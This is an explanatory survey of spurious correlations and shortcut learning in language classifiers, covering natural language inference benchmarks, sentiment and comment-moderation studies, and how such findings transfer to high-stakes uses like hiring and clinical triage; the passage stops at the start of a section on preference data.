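# Transfer of Spurious-Correlation Findings from Low-Stakes to High-Stakes Language Tasks

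## What spurious correlations are and how stakes enter

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" to a film review or "invite to interview" to a résumé. Developers usually build one by training a model on thousands of labeled texts, from which it learns patterns that predict the label. Some of these patterns are spurious correlations, which are associations between a feature of the input and the label that hold in the collected data but are not part of the task. The feature, which may be a word, a name or the length of the text, is called the cue.

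*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". The word "brilliant" makes the sentence positive, and changing the director's name would not affect that. But if most reviews of Spielberg's films in a dataset happen to be favourable, his name also predicts the label, and a model can score well by using it. Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on such a cue instead of the evidence the task is about.

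*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of the phenomenon, sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in a way that separates the cue from the label. The intended rule still works after that change. In the paper's toy experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the stars in the training pictures were always in the top right or bottom left corner. When location was controlled for, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned where the shapes were. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended cue. In the paper's language example, BERT, a widely used model, could beat chance at picking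 the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not".

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the common intuition that spurious features are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general", and observes that people often use the term without formally defining it. Statisticians mean a correlation that is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on the causal definition. The other criteria in the sample were whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether the correlation generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. Bell and Wang's example of a pneumonia detector that had learned to spot a metal token technicians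 place in the corner of chest X-rays can be faulted on any of these four grounds.

If harm is part of what makes a correlation spurious, then medicine and hiring contain more spurious correlations by definition, and it is hard even to ask whether a finding about film reviews carries over to them. Defining spurious correlations by relevance avoids this problem.

Relevance is a matter of degree, which Joshi and colleagues measure with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores near zero on both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because a reader needs it to tell whether "The differential will not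 grow" contradicts an earlier sentence, but the word alone doesn't determine the label. An ideal reader uses this cue too, so a model errs only when it relies on the cue and neglects the rest of the text. Even a name can be relevant in some contexts, as in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title conveys the opinion.

### Why ordinary training picks up cues

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model until its average error over all training examples is as small as possible. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write an example as an input x with a label y and a cue attribute a, and call each combination g = (y, a) a group. Training then minimises

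L_avg = E_g E_(x,y,a)|g [ loss(f(x), y) ]

where f is the model and E denotes an average, first within each group and then across groups in proportion to their size. The loss compares the model's output with y and makes no use of a. So the procedure cannot treat the cue as off limits, and where a cue predicts the label strongly and is easier to learn than the real evidence, the model will favour it. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

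Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 90% of the training texts. A model that uses only the cue scores 90% overall but gets every exception wrong. A second model uses the evidence in the text and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the cue agrees with the label. The first model has the lower average error on these texts. If both models are then used on texts where the cue agrees with the label only 60% of the time, the first model's accuracy falls to 60% and the second's stays at 85%. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift. Because a cue-only model's accuracy always equals the rate at which the cue agrees with the label, a high score on test data from the original source does not show that a model uses the evidence.

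Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, reveals the problem even before a shift. Two labels and a cue that is either present or absent make four groups. The cue-only model scores 100% on the two groups where cue and label agree and 0% on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% both before and after the shift. Ye and colleagues write the corresponding error as a maximum over groups g instead of an average across them. To compute worst-group accuracy, somebody has to know the cue in advance and mark which test texts contain it.

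### Testing for a cue, and what a test licenses

A more direct test is to change one cue in a text without changing the correct answer, such as by replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name, and check whether the model's prediction changes. This is called a counterfactual edit. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose prediction changes, and it is zero for a model that ignores the name. The method works well for cues like names but badly for "not", because deleting "not" usually changes the correct answer, so the prediction should change too.

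Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, borrow two terms from medical trials to assess conclusions drawn from tests in natural language processing (NLP). Internal validity is whether a conclusion is sound within the experiment. External validity is how well the result holds outside the data and setting that produced it. In their hypothetical example, a researcher collects 500 customer emails from each of two companies to train a sentiment classifier. Company A gives better service, and its emails carry the signature "FROM-ORG-A". A deep model scores over 90% by using the signature, while a simpler model that looks for words such as "great" and "mediocre" scores 75%. The claim that the deep model is better at judging sentiment lacks internal validity because it is false even for these thousand emails.

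Their proposed repair is to score texts in matched pairs, giving credit only when the model is right on both the original and a slightly altered partner. In their miniature example a model gets four of six sentences right, or 66.7%, but only one of the three pairs, or 33.3%. (Some of their alterations, such as "good" to "bad", change the correct answer on purpose, so they are not all counterfactual edits in the sense above.)

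BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, was trained on 139 positive and 1,116 negative examples to find abstracts that report phosphorylation, a chemical modification, between two named proteins. Elangovan and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that saw only surface features, such as the distance between the two protein names, and measured its agreement with the true labels and with BioBERT's predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the test set, the tree scored 0.55 against the true labels and 0.73 against BioBERT's predictions. On new abstracts, it scored 0.85 against BioBERT's predictions. BioBERT's output therefore followed the surface features more closely than the true labels did. Experts checked 30 of BioBERT's confident positive predictions on new abstracts and found 6 correct, a precision of 20%, compared with 62.5% on the test set. The sample is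 small, and the researchers acknowledge that agreement between two models does not prove that the surface features caused the good test score.

Test results can also be misleading because of leakage, a separate problem in which the input contains information that would not be available when making a real prediction. For example, a model might be tested on predicting a diagnosis from a note the doctor wrote after reaching it. The model can use that information correctly and still be useless when it has to make predictions without it.

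### Stakes

Stakes are the harm a wrong output can do to a person once someone acts on it. They depend on how a model is used, so one cannot determine them from the texts. A résumé classifier that a student builds for a course has almost no stakes until an employer starts using it to reject applicants.

The European Union's AI Act officially lists high-stakes uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, says the high-risk class is reserved for uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, an online copy of the list, includes systems that filter job applications, decide eligibility for public benefits, score creditworthiness, set priorities among emergency patients, or help a court research and interpret facts and law. AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery, is classed as high-risk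 under a separate provision. The list does not include judging the sentiment of film reviews or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

As of December 2026, the list is law, but the duties attached to it do not yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the list unchanged but postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated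 in October 2026, the standards missed two deadlines in 2025, and most are still in development.

Stakes cannot by themselves change what a model learns, because the standard training formula does not include the consequences of the model's errors for people. If a quiz and a hospital used the same texts with the same labels, the same training run would produce the same model for both. Developers who know the stakes can weight one kind of error more heavily or lower the threshold for raising an alarm, but neither step targets the spurious cue. For a model that takes written instructions, a sentence in the prompt about the gravity of the decision is part of the input, and experiments are needed to find out whether it reduces reliance on a cue.

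What stakes do change is which errors matter. Take 1,000 cases and two models. Model A makes 30 misses (it fails to flag a case that it should have flagged) and 20 false alarms. Model B makes 10 misses and 60 false alarms. By error count A is better, with 50 errors against 70, or 95% accuracy against 93%. Suppose now that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

| | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost |
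|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 × 10 + 20 = 320 |
| Model B | 10 | 60 | 70 | 10 × 10 + 60 = 160 |

B's total loss is now half of A's. The ranking reverses once a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm, so the difference need not be extreme. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) formally states that accuracy measures the loss from bad decisions only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

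Worst-group accuracy also doesn't account for how serious different errors are. A triage model that flags a message as urgent if and only if it contains the words "chest pain" would miss every urgent message without the phrase and raise a false alarm on every harmless one with it. Accuracy would be 0% in both groups, so the metric would treat them the same, although a hospital would not consider the two errors equally serious.

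### What changes along with the stakes

Even if the stakes of a task don't affect training, findings from film reviews may not hold for clinical notes. High-stakes tasks tend to differ from benchmarks in other ways, and several of these differences affect what a model learns or how well anyone can check it.

- Who writes the labels. Benchmark labels often come from paid annotators, whose habits leave cues in the text (annotation artifacts). In hiring or law the label is frequently a past decision by a recruiter or a judge. Geirhos and colleagues cite a résumé tool at Amazon that learned from earlier human decisions and came to prefer men; removing names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. When the test labels come from the same decisions, the test rewards the cue.
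- Text length. A review may run to a few sentences and a court file to many pages. Longer texts have room for more cues, and the evidence that settles the case may take up a small part of them.
- How far the cue overlaps with real evidence. A director's name is easy to rule out. A patient's age is harder, since it can be a legitimate ground for one diagnosis and a mere habit of the records for another.
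- Rarity of the positive class. Let a model catch 80% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives. Among 1,000 texts with 100 positives it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, a precision of 64%. With only 10 positives it flags 8 correctly and about 50 wrongly, and precision is 14%. The model has not changed at all. Some of BioBERT's fall from 62.5% to 20% could have this cause, if phosphorylation was rarer in the new abstracts.
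- Access to data. Anyone can download film reviews. Privacy and commercial secrecy keep most clinical notes and job applications out of reach, so fewer groups can repeat a result or try it at a second hospital.

None of these five features follows strictly from the stakes. Some low-stakes tasks have long texts and rare positives, and some high-stakes tasks have short texts. But because the features often occur together, a difference between a result on reviews and a result on medical records may come from any of them, and is weak evidence about the effect of stakes themselves.

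### Three kinds of finding

People who cite benchmark work for medicine or hiring tend to run together three questions that need separate answers.

A reliance finding shows that a model's predictions depend on a cue. There is a fairly strong argument that this kind of finding also applies to high-stakes tasks, because standard training picks up predictive, easy cues wherever they exist. This is a reason to look for cues in clinical notes, but identifying which cues they contain, if any, requires examining the notes themselves. BERT's reliance on "not" in a set of arguments doesn't provide that information.

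A size finding is a result about how large the dependence is and what makes it larger or smaller. Such results can vary widely between test sets, even within one task. Joshi and colleagues took RoBERTa-large, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on pairs that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on pairs from a challenge set and 93.6% on similar pairs from its own benchmark. The older BERT-base got 12.9% and 82.5%, respectively. The challenge set also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so some errors that look like reliance on shared words may come from unfamiliar grammar. A reader who saw only the challenge-set scores would get a very different idea of the problem, and neither set of scores is a sensible estimate for a résumé screener.

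Findings about remedies show which method reduces a model's dependence on a cue, or which of several reduces it most. The type of cue matters a good deal here. One common remedy balances the training data so that the cue and the label no longer go together. For an irrelevant cue, Joshi and colleagues expect balancing to make performance even across texts with and without the cue. For a cue like "not", they found that performance still varied after balancing, and that erasing the cue from the model's internal representation did significant damage because the model needs it. Task difficulty may also matter, and a measure based on Bayes factors is meant to capture it. Rankings of remedies are probably the most fragile results, because two methods can both help on every task and still switch ranks from one task to the next.

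## Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The task suits the study of spurious correlations because it allows a simple check. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a model that sees only hypotheses should do little better than guessing.

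Most of the work below uses two datasets. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, with premises taken from photo captions. MultiNLI has over 425,000, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. For both, researchers paid online workers to read a premise and write one hypothesis for each label.

### How the cues get in

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the cues in these datasets to the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis is vaguer and mentions at least three people. The neutral one adds a motive (she is helping to provide for her family), and the contradiction adds a negation (she is not taking money).

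Workers who have to write many hypotheses quickly will reuse the same tricks, which become statistical patterns across half a million pairs. In SNLI, words like "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, "tall" and "sad" to neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction. "Cat" probably does so because so many of the photographs described in the premises show dogs. The instructions may have contributed to these patterns, since their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors".

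Word overlap is also a cue. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, presumably because deleting words from a premise is an easy way to write an entailed hypothesis.

### Predicting the label without the premise

To find out how far the cues go, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network in this way on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. Some of their results:

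| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Software built them from linguistic annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Researchers converted science exam answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

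The hypothesis-only baseline improved most over always guessing the most common label on datasets where workers wrote the hypotheses. But it also beat the best published result for models that saw both sentences (which was 80.6%) on SPR, where workers did not write the hypotheses. Writing by paid workers is therefore only one of several sources of cues.

The hypothesis-only baseline has since become a standard check on new datasets. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) uses it to validate a Hebrew benchmark. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 76 and 88 with the premise and between 21 and 29 without it, below the chance level of 33.

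Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split the test sets into "easy" items, which it labeled correctly, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three published models they retested, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with this, but hypotheses without obvious cues may also be harder to judge for other reasons. A model that used only the classifier's cues would score 0% on the hard items, so DIIN must often have used something else.

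### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test in which word overlap does not reliably predict the label. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the hypothesis even though it contains every word of it. A model that answers "entailment" whenever it finds full overlap therefore mislabels the second pair.

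Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. In half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise. The pairs target the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it:

- The subsequence rule accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. It wrongly derives "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent rule accepts any complete grammatical unit. It wrongly derives "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

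Standard training favors these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored about 84% on MultiNLI. Its test set, HANS, checks whether models rely on simple rules, such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. All four models were nearly always right when the rules give the correct answer. When the rules give the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

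Three linguists averaged 97% on the HANS sentences, so the task is not impossibly hard. Online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels, so their errors do not appear to come from an overlap rule. Unfamiliar grammar may explain some errors on such tests, but it is a less likely cause here because McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS also tests the full model on cases where following the cue produces an error, so it is stronger evidence of reliance on the cue than a hypothesis-only baseline.

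HANS also produced an early remedy finding. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score stayed where it was. The repair was partly superficial, however. In one experiment they withheld some templates from the added pairs, including passive sentences that do entail their hypothesis, and BERT then got 0% on those. It had probably learned from the remaining passives that a passive premise means "not entailed", which is a new spurious cue. (How well MultiNLI serves for comparing remedies is the subject of a later section.)

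### Argument comprehension

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a related task in which a model must choose the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between the correct assumption, that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative that they all do. In its best run, BERT chose correctly 77% of the time, three percentage points below people without training in the task.

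Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. They describe each cue word by two quantities. Coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in only one of the two assumptions, and productivity is how often that assumption is the right one. Over the whole dataset the strongest single cue, "not", has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. In the test set the figures are 77% and 52%, so a rule that picks the assumption with "not" and otherwise guesses would get

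0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50 ≈ 51.5%

of the test items right. BERT's 71% must therefore come from many cues besides this one.

The decisive test added a copy of every item with the claim negated. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", for example, the other of the two assumptions is correct. Each assumption is right once and wrong once, so no word in it can predict the label. With BERT still trained on the original items, its accuracy fell to 53% in its best run and 50% on average.

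Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The mirrored test supports this conclusion for this training set. They also argued that cues in the reasons and claims account for the remaining six points between 71% and 77%. This argument is weaker because it compares best runs. On average, BERT did worse with the reason added (60.0%) than with the assumptions alone (65.6%). The training set had only 1,210 arguments, so the result does not show what BERT could have learned from more or better data.

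### What a hypothesis-only score shows

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) repeated the SNLI comparison with ELECTRA-Small, a compact model. The model scored 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences, where chance is 33.3%. Román Jaimes infers that any performance between 33.3% and 61.6% probably relies on spurious correlations.

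The 61.6% score comes from a separately trained model that saw only the hypothesis. It shows how well a model can do using cues in the hypothesis, but not how much the model given both sentences relies on them. That model could use the cues constantly or hardly at all, since it may have got the same items right by comparing the two sentences.

A matched-pair test can show whether a model uses the premise. The hypothesis stays the same while the premise changes, and the correct label changes with it, so a model that uses only the hypothesis can't be right on both versions. Román Jaimes's own data include such a test, with 468 hypotheses chosen for their strong cues and premises edited by a language model. The hypothesis-only model got both versions right in 0% of pairs, and the full model did so in 63.5%. The full model's answer therefore depended on the premise in at least 63.5% of these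 pairs, despite the strong cues.

Shortcut learning may well explain many of the failures in the remaining 36.5% of pairs. The full model answered 81.6% of individual items correctly, so nearly every failed pair must have contained exactly one error. A model that gives the same answer to both items in a pair would produce this pattern, but so would a small model that failed to understand the edit.

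Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, had already run a similar test with RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI hypotheses alone and 91% on full pairs. They chose 300 items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had got right and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label. RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten items right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for neutral to entailment, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

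A dataset can contain spurious cues even if a partial-input baseline, which sees only the premise or only the hypothesis, fails to predict the labels. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) planted one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis so that only the combination revealed the label. In the strictest version, neither sentence alone gave better than chance accuracy, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either. Word overlap is a naturally occurring cue of this type, because measuring it requires both sentences.

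### Current models

Small models still fail HANS. When Min, Yang and Wein (2025) reran BERT for *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, it scored 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports almost the same HANS score for BERT. Gemma 3 1B, a much newer model with a billion parameters, scored 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

Larger language models, which answer from a written instruction without training on the dataset, do far better. Min and colleagues measured 82% on HANS for GPT-4o. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the older GPT-4 on the pairs where the rules give the wrong answer. GPT-4 got 100% of the overlap pairs right, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80% of the constituent pairs. Llama 2 13B got 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%.

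Prompts can change these scores a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the overlap pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while GPT-4's hardly changed. A higher HANS score also doesn't always mean better comprehension. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal representation of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The representation had mostly made the model more likely to deny entailment.

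HANS scores for the newest large models are scarce, partly because developers rarely report inference benchmarks. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that only one major release, GPT-3's, included an inference score. The most informative recent evidence is in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on new items that none of them could have seen in training. Of these items, 168 imitate MultiNLI's style, including its cues, and 148 avoid the best-known hypothesis cues. The models got 98–100% of the MultiNLI-style items right and 93–98% of the others. The difference was five points or less for each model, so these models hardly need the cues when the text is intact.

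They can still use them when the text is damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns and computed how much of its above-chance accuracy each model retained:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 60% on a three-label task retains 47% of its above-chance accuracy. With nouns removed, the eight models retained 50–75% on MultiNLI-style items and 37–57% on cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs kept, which removes "not", "no" and "never", all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free items. This is good evidence that current models have learned the association between such words and the labels.

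The exact percentages are less reliable because most items had a single volunteer annotator, the researchers discarded any item whose annotators disagreed with the intended label, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The experiment also didn't control for word overlap, so it cannot replace a HANS result.

### What is peculiar to this case

The paid writers received a label first and then wrote a text to fit it, so the label produced the cue. Clinical notes and court files exist before anyone labels them, so any cues in them must arise in another way. Replacing the paid writers with language models doesn't remove the problem, since *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that model-written hypotheses also contain words that give away the label.

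The texts are also very short. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, so a single "nobody" is a large part of the input. Researchers can easily remove the premise, or rewrite it by hand without changing anything else. Long documents rarely divide so neatly into a part that may contain cues and a part that contains the evidence.

The cue is also logically independent of the answer. "Not" affects what a hypothesis means, but how often workers used it in contradictions has no bearing on whether a given hypothesis follows from its premise. Success without the premise is therefore suspicious, though in other fields success without the supporting text may be legitimate. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, and the models they tested retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance. The questions contained no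 detectable cues, so the models most likely relied on medical knowledge. On a diagnostic task, the same test could not easily show whether a model was using a shortcut or medical knowledge.

Finally, no one makes a decision based on whether the actor paid the judge, so there are no real cases in which to measure how often a shortcut causes an error or how much harm the error does. McCoy and colleagues chose to make half of the HANS pairs non-entailments, and BERT's 52% reflects that choice.

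## One search procedure applied to inference, sentiment, comment moderation and preference data

Shortcut findings from different tasks are hard to compare when different teams studied them with different methods. *UNMASK*, published by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava in August 2026, removes much of that difficulty by applying one automated procedure, also named UNMASK, to sentence-pair inference, film reviews, comments on news articles and human preferences between chatbot answers. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa on both inference and comments, but only BERT on film reviews and no model on the preference data.

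### How the search works

GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them, so the search doesn't need a list of suspected cues to start from. Each proposal must include a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For negation, the code checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a fixed list, such as "never", "no" or "can't". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and a further step merges near-duplicates. On MultiNLI, this process reduced 625 proposals to 172.

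A statistical filter then looks for proposals that go together with a label. It relies on the odds ratio. The odds of a label are the number of texts that have it divided by the number that don't, and the odds ratio divides the odds among texts with the cue by the odds among texts without it. A value of 1 means no association. For negation, the published figures correspond to a sample of 300 pairs, 100 per label, in which about 32 contradictions and 28 other pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis:

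OR = (32 / 28) / (68 / 172) ≈ 2.9

The procedure tests cues on 70% of a 5,000-text sample and again on the other 30%. A cue passes if, in both parts, its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and its association with the label is statistically significant. The procedure then ranks the passing cues and keeps the top ten, using a score that gives equal weight to the log odds ratio, precision (the share of texts with the cue that have the label) and coverage (the share of the label's texts that contain the cue).

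Counterfactual edits then test whether a classifier uses these cues. GPT-4o writes the edits, the Python code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the new text without knowing what it should be. For each pair of texts, the paired probability shift is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where the label is the one the cue points to. If a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 80% before the edit and 70% after it, the shift is −10 percentage points. A cue counts as used if the probability falls by more than three points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. This measure can pick up a dependence that the flip rate misses, since a probability can fall a long way without changing the prediction.

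A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label and 98 lost the cue. A bigger weakness is that texts often contain several of the ten cues, and by default GPT-4o removes them together. One edit to a sentence pair about temples in Nepal removed four cues. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shift is therefore an upper limit on what each cue contributes.

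### Inference

BERT used nine of the ten MultiNLI cues and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same cues in all three training runs. The search found word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand, as well as hypotheses much longer than their premise, a cue for the "neutral" label. Removing an overlap cue lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points.

The gap between BERT's nine cues and RoBERTa's six is smaller than it sounds, because the count depends partly on how finely the search divides similar cues. Three of BERT's nine are different thresholds for word overlap, and five are variations on words like "no", "never" and "always". RoBERTa used overlap, length and two of those five variations, so both models relied on the same three families of cue.

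Neither model met the test for using the cue with the highest odds ratio (10.01), which pairs a word like "always" or "every" in the premise with one like "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. This is true in general, but the example supports it only weakly. The reported precision and coverage imply that the odds ratio rests on about six sentence pairs in the validation sample, five of them contradictions. The counterfactual test had only 27 pairs, and the probability of contradiction fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the cues that BERT was judged to use. With so few pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so BERT may well use this cue.

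### Sentiment

The sentiment tests used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). The statistical filter again returned ten cues for each, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues appeared in enough texts to test. BERT used none of them, and the average shift was −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB.

This result does not show that sentiment classifiers avoid shortcuts, because nearly all the candidates were words like "superb", "excellent", "stupid" and "worst", which express the reviewer's opinion and so are not spurious. GPT-4o was instructed to propose only patterns that the task does not need, but the ranking favors any strong association with the label, and in film reviews the strongest associations are with opinion words. No director's name reached the top ten, but a name that predicted the label more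 weakly than those words would probably not have ranked that high. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cues of that kind.

The null result is also consistent with BERT using opinion words. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so a review that lost "superb" still praised the film in some other way, and BERT evidently recognised the praise. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead used a method called LEACE to erase the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the cue words, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. This drop fits their description of the cues as the surface form of the label, but not their other description of them as correlations that models "have learned to ignore".

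The sentiment experiment also used only one training run of one model. It does show that the procedure can return a null result and that acting on unconfirmed cues achieves little, since most remedies aimed at these words changed IMDB accuracy by less than half a point.

### Comment moderation

In the CivilComments dataset, human raters labeled reader comments on news articles as toxic or not. The version used here has about 269,000 training comments and records which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Combining the two labels with the eight identities gives 16 groups. BERT with standard training correctly classified 92.6% of all test comments but only 59.0% of its worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians.

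The search had no access to the identity labels, yet six of the ten cues it returned were made of identity terms, and together they covered every identity except male and female. A seventh was made of words about racism and sexism. The last three were insults such as "idiot", interjections, and frequent use of "you". When GPT-4o removed co-occurring cues together, the test showed that both classifiers used all ten. In a stricter test, which removed one cue and left the others in place, BERT still used every cue except interjections, which narrowly failed.

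The shifts are much larger than for inference. Removing religious terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, removing other identity cues lowered it by a similar amount or more, and removing insults lowered it by 67. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, just as "superb" is real evidence of praise, so another null result would have been unsurprising. The results likely differ because a film review usually repeats its verdict in several ways, while a short comment may contain only one openly hostile word. A large shift does not prove that a cue is spurious. Someone still has to judge whether the cue is part of the task, which is hard for "you" because it is common in both personal attacks and ordinary replies.

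Edits to real comments are also harder to get right than edits to test sentences. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tried simple swaps on CivilComments, such as "Christian" for "Muslim". Two judges both accepted only 13% of the swaps in one set and 29% in another, mostly because changing the group changes the claim. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" makes it a different accusation. Free rewriting by GPT-4o avoids some of these problems, and the human reviewer found that 49 of 50 CivilComments edits kept their label. However, removing a group from a comment about that group will often change more than the cue.

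### Preference data

RewardBench 2 contains prompts with answers people preferred and answers they rejected. Developers use it to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search and the statistical filter on this benchmark, separately for each of six parts.

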